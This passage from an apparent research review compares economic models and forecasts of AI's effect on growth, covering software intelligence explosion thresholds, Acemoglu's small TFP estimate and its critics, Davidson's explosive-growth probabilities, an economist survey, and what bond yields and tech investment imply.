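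The numerator of the ratio is the worst-measured part. Tadepalli draws 200,000 combinations of inputs from their ranges, and both conditions for a software-driven explosion hold in 49% of them. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% shows how evenly the published evidence falls on either side of the threshold, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability. Efficiency has lower returns than capability in 80% of the draws, and this result is more robust because it doesn't depend on whether either is above or below 1.

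Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests some reasons. Better data may account for most of what researchers have counted as better algorithms, and much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes that help only in larger training runs. If so, part of past software progress came from having more chips, and AI with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat that part. Epoch AI also thinks that some analyses of a software intelligence explosion used overly conservative estimates, and correcting those would raise rS. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models, and proposes experiments to settle it. More years of the same statistics would help little, since staff, chips and algorithms have all grown together.

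### Whether software alone is enough

Every estimate in the table treats researchers as the input to software research. Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and Davidson and colleagues' condition has no term for experiments. If AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips, experiments could become the bottleneck.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the labs used much more of it per researcher, which they would not have done if they needed the two in fixed proportions. The paper estimates σ between computing and researchers at 2.58, far above 1. On that estimate, AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips.

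Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, in which case even a constant human staff could produce one. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

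The choice of measure determines the regime. They lean slightly toward the version with large experiments. Their caution is justified because the data cover four companies for about a decade, and their estimates of research computing apply a single ratio, reported for OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year.

This depends on how much small experiments can teach about large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small scales, and that AI might learn to do it better. However, some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. Besides diminishing returns, they list three further obstacles, for which there is even less evidence: research may run short of data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes take time. They conclude that the feedback has not reached the threshold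 but is probably approaching it.

Davidson and Korinek are coauthors of that paper, so it is not an independent check on their model. Samuel Hammond is also a coauthor, which is more surprising because in 2023 he dismissed explosive growth as a trivial consequence of knife-edge dynamics. But worrying that software will speed up AI research for a few years does not require a model of the world economy, and it is compatible with Hammond's doubts about sustained growth of 30% a year.

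Software could also pass the threshold without much effect on output. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, better software raises AI labor equally in every sector. Cunningham and colleagues instead separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve AI, from "broad" ones that matter elsewhere. AI could become extremely good at making training runs cheaper and still be poor at running a hospital. The software loop would then accelerate while the production term stayed small, and a GDP forecast based on the sum would be too high.

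### How long one round takes

The condition adds up the loops as if they all ran at the same speed. A new algorithm can go into use almost at once, but Chan and colleagues point out that a better chip needs years of manufacturing and construction. The chip loop has the weight of 5, so the feedback that brings the threshold down to 13% is among the slowest to arrive.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay in its equations. A small gain in capability grows if R, the return from one round of feedback, is greater than 1. It grows at a rate of ln R/τ, where τ is the time a round takes, so τ affects the speed of growth but not the regime. If R were 1.33, the sum in the six-year simulation, a gain would double every 2.4 rounds. That is 2.4 months if a round takes a month, and about seven years if a round takes three years.

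The paper concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that R exceeds 1, because more money, chips and staff raise capabilities either way. Staff is more than doubling every year and computing power is doubling every seven months, so AI would be improving quickly even if R did not exceed 1.

Ord shows that the delay can also prevent a singularity. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit into six years, and each adds a finite amount, so output cannot become infinite however strong the feedback is. A singularity requires rounds to shrink toward zero fast enough that their total length is finite. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, because their total length has no limit. If the first round lasts a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two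 years. Training runs for the largest models now take three months or more, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that a round can become arbitrarily short.

Ord's result removes the singularity from the forecast, but growth with a fixed delay can still outpace any exponential, which Ord regards as the default outcome of strong feedback. Ord also thinks the model of Davidson and colleagues does not set an upper limit on acceleration. Its software loop makes AI workers cheaper and more numerous but not more intelligent, although AI researchers could work on that too. Ord therefore calls the process a labor explosion and thinks a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing.

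## Acemoglu's ten-year estimate: a number its author defends

The models so far get fast growth from feedback, in which AI helps to produce more AI, and their dates depend on how strong and how quick that feedback is. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, leaves the feedback out and defends the number he gets. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates that AI will raise American TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The paper first circulated in April 2024, so the decade ends in about 2034.

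### Four numbers multiplied together

The calculation relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task becomes slightly cheaper to do, the economy's productivity rises by the percentage saved times the task's share of GDP. For example, if deliveries cost 5% of GDP and become 10% cheaper, the economy can make the same goods with 0.5% fewer resources and use the rest to produce about 0.5% more. Firms might also reorganize around the cheaper deliveries, but for a small change this adds almost nothing, because firms that were already minimizing their costs have little to gain from it. The modeler therefore doesn't need σ, the hardest number to estimate in the other models.

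Acemoglu needs only the share of the economy that AI affects and the average saving there, and he gets each from two numbers. Tasks exposed to AI, meaning those it could largely do, make up 19.9% of GDP, going by ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues gave to thousands of work tasks. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these, a figure from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. Where firms use AI, it saves 27% of labor costs, the average from one study of customer service agents and one of professional writers. Labor makes up 57% of the cost of these tasks. The product is

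0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0070.

AI thus affects 4.6% of the economy and cuts costs there by about 15%. The first draft's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the gain at 0.71%. The later figure of 0.66% is consistent with a labor share of about 0.53 and no change in the other inputs.

Acemoglu considers even this too high. The early studies cover tasks that AI learns easily because the results are easy to judge. Some of the decade's gains would have to come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and nobody can score the outcome objectively. Allowing for these harder tasks lowers the estimate to a little over 0.5%.

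### The same formula with other inputs

Four other studies use this formula or a close variant: Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024); Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), written for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy research group; *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues for the OECD; and Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which adds an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers.

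| | Tasks exposed to AI | Share of these where firms use AI | Gain on those tasks | Added growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25%, rising to 40% | 0.2 at the peak |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US and UK | 10–80%, depending on the sector | 30–60% by 2034 | 30% | 0.4–1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 |
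| Merali | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 1.8 |

The OECD row is for labor productivity, which rises about one and a half times as much as TFP in these calculations. Acemoglu's figure for labor productivity is about 0.1.

Arnon's exposure figure is twice Acemoglu's, although both come from the same ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories by how much of the work AI could do, and gave each category a score from 0 to 1. A task scored 0.5 if AI could do 50–90% of it. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took 0.5 to mean 50% of the work and excluded the whole category, because he counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half. Arnon counts these tasks at 70%. He also gives tasks in the 90–99% category a weight of 95%, where Acemoglu gives them 75%. The difference comes from how the two economists read the scores, so they may not disagree about AI itself. Arnon's reading seems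 better because it follows the original definitions.

Aghion and Bunel take their 60% exposure figure from a study of which human abilities AI matches, rather than which tasks it can do. The figure is a share of tasks, and they assume the share of GDP is similar. Their result is almost ten times Acemoglu's. Exposure accounts for a factor of 3, the share of tasks where AI is profitable for 2.2, and the cost saving for 1.5. With the lowest and highest inputs they consider plausible, the result ranges from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from Acemoglu's own research center, the MIT Stone Center, compares the two forecasts to show how inputs shape predictions.

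Aghion and Bunel make a strong case against the 23%. Svanberg and colleagues estimated it at current costs, so using it for a decade assumes that AI will not get cheaper. In Svanberg's scenarios, the profitable share reaches about 50% within ten years if costs fall by about 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year. The study also covers only computer vision, while most of the exposed tasks would be done by language models.

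Merali drops this input, in effect setting it to 100%, reasoning that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wage. But firms face other costs. Aghion and Bunel note that factories kept the steam age's central drive shaft for decades after adopting electric power, and that productivity rose only after each machine got its own motor and managers could rearrange the floor. Filippucci and colleagues replace the input with a forecast of the share of American firms using AI in their core business by 2034, which is 30% if AI spreads like electricity and about 60% if it spreads like mobile phones. Even the higher figure is far below Merali's 100%.

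Filippucci and colleagues also do not multiply by labor's share. A faster worker uses an office and a computer for less time, so they count the 30% as a saving on all costs. This alone raises the result by a factor of 1.75 compared with Acemoglu's method. An earlier version, *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), found 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) raises the upper end to 0.9 with data for 65 American industries.

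### The experiment behind the 20%

Merali gave over 500 professionals a realistic task, such as revising a financial report or analyzing a test of two web pages. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 AI models, from weak to strong. Each earned a fixed sum for acceptable work and a bonus for good work. Excluding bonuses, people with AI earned 81% more per minute, which is a measure of speed. Work went about 8% faster for each year later that a model was released.

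Merali extends this trend. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, a task would take 0.92^5 = 66% of the time it takes with AI now, so a worker would be 1.813/0.66 = 2.75 times as productive as one without AI. That is a gain of 175%, and

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 0.199,

or about 20% over the decade.

Merali's estimate is 28 times the 0.7% from Acemoglu's inputs. The higher gain that Merali measured contributes a factor of 3, and the extrapolation contributes 2.2. The largest factor, 4.3, comes from dropping the 23%, which the experiment did not test. Restoring the 23% lowers Merali's estimate to 4.6%.

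The measured gain may also differ outside the laboratory, since the tasks took 20 to 60 minutes and a consultant's project takes weeks. On tasks that needed several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Merali points out that the participants had only a chat window, so the experiment probably understates what AI agents could do on them. The best models working alone earned grades above 6 out of 7, but people using them averaged about 4.3, no better than people using weak models. The gain may therefore depend on how far firms let AI work without a person, and the formula has no input for that.

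Anthropic's estimates show how much this input can change without any new experiment. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* put the gain at 1.8 points of labor productivity a year, using its model Claude's estimates of the time it saved people. The figure fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 after Anthropic allowed for tasks at which Claude fails, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Accounting for bottleneck tasks lowered it further. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Anthropic's range with Acemoglu's estimate and attributes the gap to a real disagreement about what AI does when people use it, since both use the same accounting.

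### Why the number can be so precise

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. For larger ones, σ matters again. If freed workers can move to other tasks, output rises by a factor of

[1 − s + s·m^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where s is the share of GDP that workers earn on the affected tasks, and m is how many times as productive they become. With Acemoglu's inputs, s is 2.6% and m is 1.27, if one reads the 27% as a gain in output per hour. With Merali's, s is 11.3% and m is 2.75.

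| σ between affected tasks and the rest | Gain with Acemoglu's inputs | Gain with Merali's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.59% | 9.7% |
| 1 | 0.63% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 0.70% | 19.9% |

Simple multiplication gives the last row, the result for σ = 2. The choice of σ hardly matters for Acemoglu, whose results all fall within a range of 0.15 points. But Merali's 20% holds only if the affected tasks easily replace the others, and with weak links it falls by half or more. The result of extending the trend also depends on σ. In the tenth year, Merali's gain on each task would pass 300%, which would raise output by 36% under simple multiplication but by only 13% with σ = 0.5.

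Acemoglu can leave out most of what the other modelers argue about because the changes he considers are small. But his formula can't produce a change of regime, whatever the inputs. Suppose every task were exposed, every firm used AI for all of them, and AI cut labor costs to zero. The formula would give a gain of 57%, equivalent to 4.6% a year for a decade, and no further gain afterwards. In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, full automation of production makes growth accelerate without limit. The results differ because Acemoglu's formula has no equation for capital or ideas. Higher output never leads to more machines or better technology, so ε in the toy equation is zero by construction.

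In Arnon's projection, AI adds 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 in 2032. Then firms run out of new places to use it, and the contribution shrinks to less than 0.04. In 2075, output is 3.7% higher than it would be without AI, and growth is almost back to its earlier rate.

### Acemoglu's reasons and the critics' replies

Acemoglu knows that AI could do more than his formula allows. He leaves out its effects on scientific discovery because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within ten years. He also distinguishes four ways AI could affect the economy. It could take over tasks, help workers with the tasks they keep, get better at tasks that machines already do, and create new tasks. His estimate covers the first two. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* goes through all four in asking why he differs so much from other economists.

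In Jones and Tonetti's model, nearly all the gain from automation comes from the third channel. Acemoglu's inputs describe the tools of about 2023, so his estimate excludes this channel by design. The effect of excluding it may be small over one decade, as Jones and Tonetti's slow case suggests, but it grows every year.

Aghion and Bunel object that the formula leaves out AI's help in producing ideas, which could raise growth permanently. They call their own 0.68-point estimate a lower bound in this respect, but warn that a few dominant technology companies could hold growth back. Arnon and Merali also list this omission as a limitation.

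Acemoglu's judgment about research has probably held up worst of any part of his argument, given how much of its own research Anthropic now leaves to AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. But they expect growth of only 4–5% a year over the next 10 to 15 years and call 10% extremely unlikely, because economic forces delay the effect on GDP. A reader can therefore reject Acemoglu's premise about AI and still accept much of his caution about the next decade. Growth of 4–5% would still be more than double the present American rate, however, and would mean his estimate was too low by a factor of at least 30.

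Acemoglu has kept to his position. In a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he writes that AI is still far from reliable enough to automate whole jobs and will fully replace less than 5% of work in the next ten years. In 2024 he expected it to affect 4.6% of tasks. The two figures measure different things, since fully replacing work is a stricter test than affecting it, but his estimate is still small after two years of much better models.

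His main argument in the essay is that a capability can be far from a useful product. The dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking reached 95% accuracy in 1997, but consumers saw little benefit for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and incompatible software. This is a fair warning about adoption, but weaker evidence about AI that can write its own software and so do part of the integration work.

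On agents, Acemoglu grants that there is "no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities". *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) reprints this from questions he posted in October. Acemoglu thinks people confuse intelligence with goal-driven, autonomous behavior, which plants and insects also have, and that AI companies may be building "distorted intelligence". This concerns the dangers of agents more than their output, because an agent doesn't need to be intelligent in his sense to reduce the cost of processing an insurance claim.

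### What the data can show so far

Since 2024, researchers have measured the saving per task more often than the other inputs. Arnon lists seven studies with gains from around 10% to 55% and an average of about 25%, close to Acemoglu's 27%. Merali's 81% is far higher. The exposure ratings describe what language models of 2023 could do, and even the OECD's "expanded" version only adds software built on those models. The 23% still comes from a study of computer vision. Yet exposure or use accounts for the largest part of the gap with Acemoglu in both Aghion and Bunel's estimate and Merali's.

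National statistics can't settle the matter yet. American productivity grew by 1.8% a year over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026), which describes a scenario in which AI raises this to 2.5%. Growth has picked up recently, but in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve say they think the pickup likely reflects forces that were at work before generative AI spread. They did most of their analysis by June, and found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity had been small so far and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

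This is what Acemoglu predicted, but the higher estimates fit it nearly as well. Arnon's estimate for 2025 is a hundredth of a point, which would be too small to detect, and the OECD's adoption curve also starts slowly. The estimates differ mostly in their implications for the early 2030s.

Ordinary fluctuations in productivity growth make the wait longer. Suppose growth typically differs from its trend by a percentage point in any given year. The average over two years would then have a standard error of 0.7 points. If AI's contribution arrived evenly, it would take about five years to tell 0.1 points a year from 1 point, and about 400 years to tell 0.1 from nothing. Aggregate data could therefore refute Acemoglu's estimate within a few years if AI's effect is large, but cannot practically distinguish the estimate from zero. Surveys of how many firms use AI, which tasks they use it for and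 how much it saves them would test the estimate sooner, because they measure its inputs directly.

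## Putting probabilities on regimes: Davidson's report, a survey of economists, and market data

Telling the growth regimes apart statistically will take years, but some forecasters have already assigned them probabilities. They base these on the models, expert opinion or investor behavior.

### Two judgments multiplied

The best-known of these probabilities come from Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker then named Open Philanthropy. The report defined explosive growth as growth above 30% a year. Coefficient Giving wanted to know how far away transformative AI was. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that it would arrive by 2100, defining it as AI that makes world output grow by 20–30% a year. Davidson asked whether economics gave strong grounds to dismiss an estimate like hers.

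The historical record supports two different growth forecasts. Output per person in the leading countries has grown at a steady 2% or so a year for 150 years. But world output growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Extending that acceleration gives growth of 30% a year within decades. Roodman fitted an equation to the world output record and got a median of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% interval from 2034 to 2065.

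Davidson's explanation covers both patterns. Until about 1880, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then families in rich countries began having fewer children as incomes rose, and the loop broke. AI that could do people's work would restore it, because an economy can turn output into more AI.

The evidence for the older loop is thin but suggestive. The economist Michael Kremer compared five isolated regions and found that their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. Chance alone would produce that match 1 time in 120. But Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Growth around the industrial revolution was also faster than Roodman's equation predicts, which suggests a separate one-time jump.

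Davidson then weighed theories of why modern growth has been steady. He gave about 75% to the view that it was steady because the population, and so the number of researchers, kept rising, as in Jones's ideas equation. Most theories in which growth stays steady without a rising population need a parameter to have one exact value. The view he favored implies that growth will slow this century as population growth slows, unless AI can replace workers, in which case it implies explosive growth. Steady 2% growth until 2100 therefore had the weakest theoretical support, although it was close to what economists expected. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. They saw data only for the twentieth century and were not asked about extreme outcomes.

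Davidson multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that explosive growth then follows, which gives a chance of more than 10% of explosive growth this century. In setting the second probability, he allowed for objections such as tasks that nobody can automate. He had less than 50% confidence that some bottleneck would prevent growth of 30%, and admitted to having spent very little time on the question. His probability for the arrival of AI lies between estimates that differ widely.

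| Chance that such AI arrives | If explosive growth follows in 1 case in 3 | If it follows in 1 case in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (Davidson's comparison with past technologies, by 2080) | 5% | 8% |
| 30% (the figure in the product) | 10% | 15% |
| 70% (Cotra's estimate, by 2080) | 23% | 35% |

Going from the lowest to the highest estimate of AI's arrival changes the answer almost fivefold, and growth theory gives no basis for choosing between them. The economics supports only the weaker claim that explosive growth is not absurd if the AI exists. Davidson also took the negative results of Nordhaus's tests as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years, so most of his 10% probability fell in the decades after 2040.

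### Even odds of what?

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, went through a dozen arguments for and against, and rated how likely each was to be decisive. One argument on their list needs no new ideas at all, only a growing stock of digital workers. They estimated that the human brain does about 3×10^22 operations a year, and that a dollar of computer hardware supplies 2×10^18 a year. A digital worker as efficient as a brain would then cost about $15,000. In their model, growth passes 30% a year if the cost c of a digital worker satisfies

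c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. At $15,000, saving 20% is enough, which is ordinary for a Western country. At $50,000, the economy would have to save 46%. The calculation is a conditional forecast that depends heavily on software becoming as efficient as the brain.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by 2100 at about even, meaning the chance that both happen. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports this as the chance of explosive growth if AI capable of widespread automation arrives. If such AI has a 70% chance of arriving, even odds of both events imply a 71% chance of explosive growth given its arrival. Even odds of explosive growth given its arrival would imply only a 35% chance of both. Erdil and Besiroglu also quote Davidson's conditional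 figure as 30%, when it was "more than a third".

Both sets of authors have since said more about AI than about growth. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that a model Davidson published in 2023 gave 2043 as the median date for transformative AI. Combined with the earlier conditional probability of one third, that date alone would raise the 2021 result from 10% to at least 17%. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040.

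### A survey that separates the condition from its effect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked conditional questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Halperin and Trammell, who work on models of explosive growth, are coauthors, and Coefficient Giving funded the research.

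Respondents estimated the probability of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios specify what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, but not how much firms use it.

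On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%. The table shows median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
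| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall figure of 2.5% is above most official and private forecasts, even though it looks like business as usual. Eight of the nine forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–29 are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two for the late 2040s are lower, at 1.3% and 1.6%, partly because the population is aging. The economists therefore seem to have already included some gains from AI.

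The economists' overall forecast is low because they think that even AI that surpasses people at most things would add only about a point to growth, not because they give that rapid scenario a probability of just 14%. Weighting their median forecasts for 2025–29 by their scenario probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0% + 0.47 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3%, or about 2.5%. If they had expected growth of 20% in the rapid scenario, the same weights would give 4.8%.

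The results call for caution because only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, which took about eight hours. The economists who answered were younger and less cited than those who did not, though reweighting them by experience and region made little difference to the results. The survey also displayed historical growth rates prominently, which may have pulled the answers toward those rates.

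### The same scenario in the models

If growth follows the economists' medians, output in 2050 is about 25% higher in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast, and about 50% higher than under the official forecasts. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-links formula, AI that did half of all paid work in unlimited amounts would raise output by 19% if σ is 0.3 and by 50% if σ is 0.5. The economists therefore expect roughly the gain from that formula, spread over 25 years. The growth rate they forecast also hardly rises between the two periods, which fits a one-time gain better than an accelerating regime.

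Models in which firms automate most tasks produce much faster growth. In GATE, growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation after Epoch AI turns on every feature that should slow it. The threshold of Davidson, Halperin and coauthors is 13% automation. Even Acemoglu's formula, which has no feedback, gives 4.6% a year for a decade if AI does every task for free.

Most of this gap comes from the difference between what AI can do and what firms use it for. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. They expect labor to receive 45% of income in 2050, whereas in models of full automation its share falls toward zero. In their written reasons, they most often cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity.

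The definition of the scenario also lowers the expected gain. Under that definition, AI reaches a capability once it costs no more than a person, but in Jones and Tonetti's model, switching to AI adds nothing when the two cost the same. The scenarios do not specify how fast the machines improve afterwards. The economists' 3.5% forecast is therefore compatible with a model in which heavy automation makes growth explosive, provided that heavy automation arrives much later than the capability.

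This defense has limits. AI that surpassed people at most cognitive tasks could do much of the kind of redesign that delayed the gains from electric power. The economists' range also widens in this scenario, with a median 90th-percentile forecast of 7% for the late 2040s, compared with 9.3% for AI experts. Karger and colleagues cut off the distributions at 10%, and some experts gave figures well above that. Still, no group's median came close to 30%.

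### What the respondents disagree about

Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Share of total variance in GDP growth | Within a scenario | Between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Differences between forecasters | 16.1% | 0.3% |

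Disagreement about AI's progress would appear in the bottom right cell, and disagreement about its economic effect in the bottom left. On this measure, about 98% of the disagreement is about the effect. But disagreement between forecasters is small compared with each forecaster's own uncertainty, which accounts for most of the variation.

The 0.3% is so small largely because economists expect the rapid scenario to have little effect on growth. A quarter of them gave the scenario a probability of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If the scenario adds one point to growth, going from 7% to 20% raises the overall forecast by 0.13 points. If it added twenty points, the same change would raise the forecast by 2.7 points, more than the whole spread of economists' forecasts within the scenario. The result holds for this group, but it cannot show why economists disagree with people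 who expect explosive growth.

Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have pictured the same scenario differently, so some disagreement about AI would be counted as disagreement about economics. They think this effect was limited, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robots. Another panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts.

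### What bond prices should reveal

Investors risk money on the future, so their beliefs might be a better guide than a survey. Chow and colleagues argue that the place to look is the long-term real interest rate, the return on lending after inflation. In the simplest model,

r = ρ + x + η·g,

where ρ is impatience, x is the yearly chance of human extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow now, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to save. Either belief raises r. Share prices are a poorer signal, because fast growth and extinction push them in different directions.

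Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates on inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia came before faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. They found the same link in 89 countries using surveys of expected inflation. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates, had found a weak or negative link. In the blog post that grew into the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

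Bond yields are a clear signal only of strong beliefs about AI. Suppose investors see a probability p that, before a 30-year bond matures, AI either kills everyone or makes people so rich that the repayment is worthless to them. The bond then loses a share p of its value, and its yield rises by −ln(1−p)/30. That is 0.35 percentage points for p = 10%, which is Davidson's figure, about 1 point for 25%, and 2.3 points for 50%. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the yield on 30-year inflation-protected Treasuries was 2.7% in May 2026. A 50% chance would leave only 0.4 points of that yield for impatience and ordinary growth together, which is hard to believe. A 10% chance would be undetectable, because nobody knows to within a third of a point what the yield would be without AI.

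### Yields that moved the wrong way

Using changes in yields avoids the problem of the unknown level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied US government bond yields around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. It remained when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three releases and when they controlled for other economic news.

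In the simple model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If those effects lasted, thirty releases would have cut expected growth by 1.5 points, most of the usual 2%. Alternatively, investors must have started in 2022 with a yearly chance of an extreme outcome of at least 2.9%, or about 60% over 30 years. Neither is plausible, so either the effects fade or the simple model is wrong.

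Several economists have proposed ways in which good news about AI could lower yields:

- Caleb Maresca's model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows people to differ in wealth. The gains go to owners of risky assets, while the households that set the price of safe bonds lose. The risk-free rate falls to near zero although growth rises from 2% to 11%.
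- Howard Kung, James Paron and a coauthor argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that people who hold Treasuries are implicitly betting on productivity. Faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its debt safer.
- Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI's gains go to wealthy people who save much of their income, which raises demand for safe assets.

In Maresca's earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the expectation of transformative AI raises interest rates. Maresca's two models thus give opposite effects on rates, depending on who gains and who trades bonds. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different problem, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If future growth comes mainly as new goods that money cannot buy today, such as much longer lives,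 people may want to save more for it.

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren finds that bond yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This would make sense if investors care about who captures the gains from AI, but the evidence comes from a short and unusual period. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that their data cannot distinguish between the explanations. The bond market therefore shows that AI news matters to investors, but not which growth regime they expect.

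### Beliefs inferred from budgets

Wachter and Wachter instead infer what companies must believe to invest as much as they do. This reverses the approach of GATE, which computes how much a planner who knew the future would spend. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The forecast for 2026 is $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

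They assume that the companies at least break even, and that the best stock of AI capital rises in proportion to its productivity. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, $155 billion a year maintained a stock of $620 billion before the boom. Suppose productivity then multiplies by m. The companies replace what wore out, expand the stock to 620m, and replace a quarter of that in each of the next three years. Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion for 2024–27 gives

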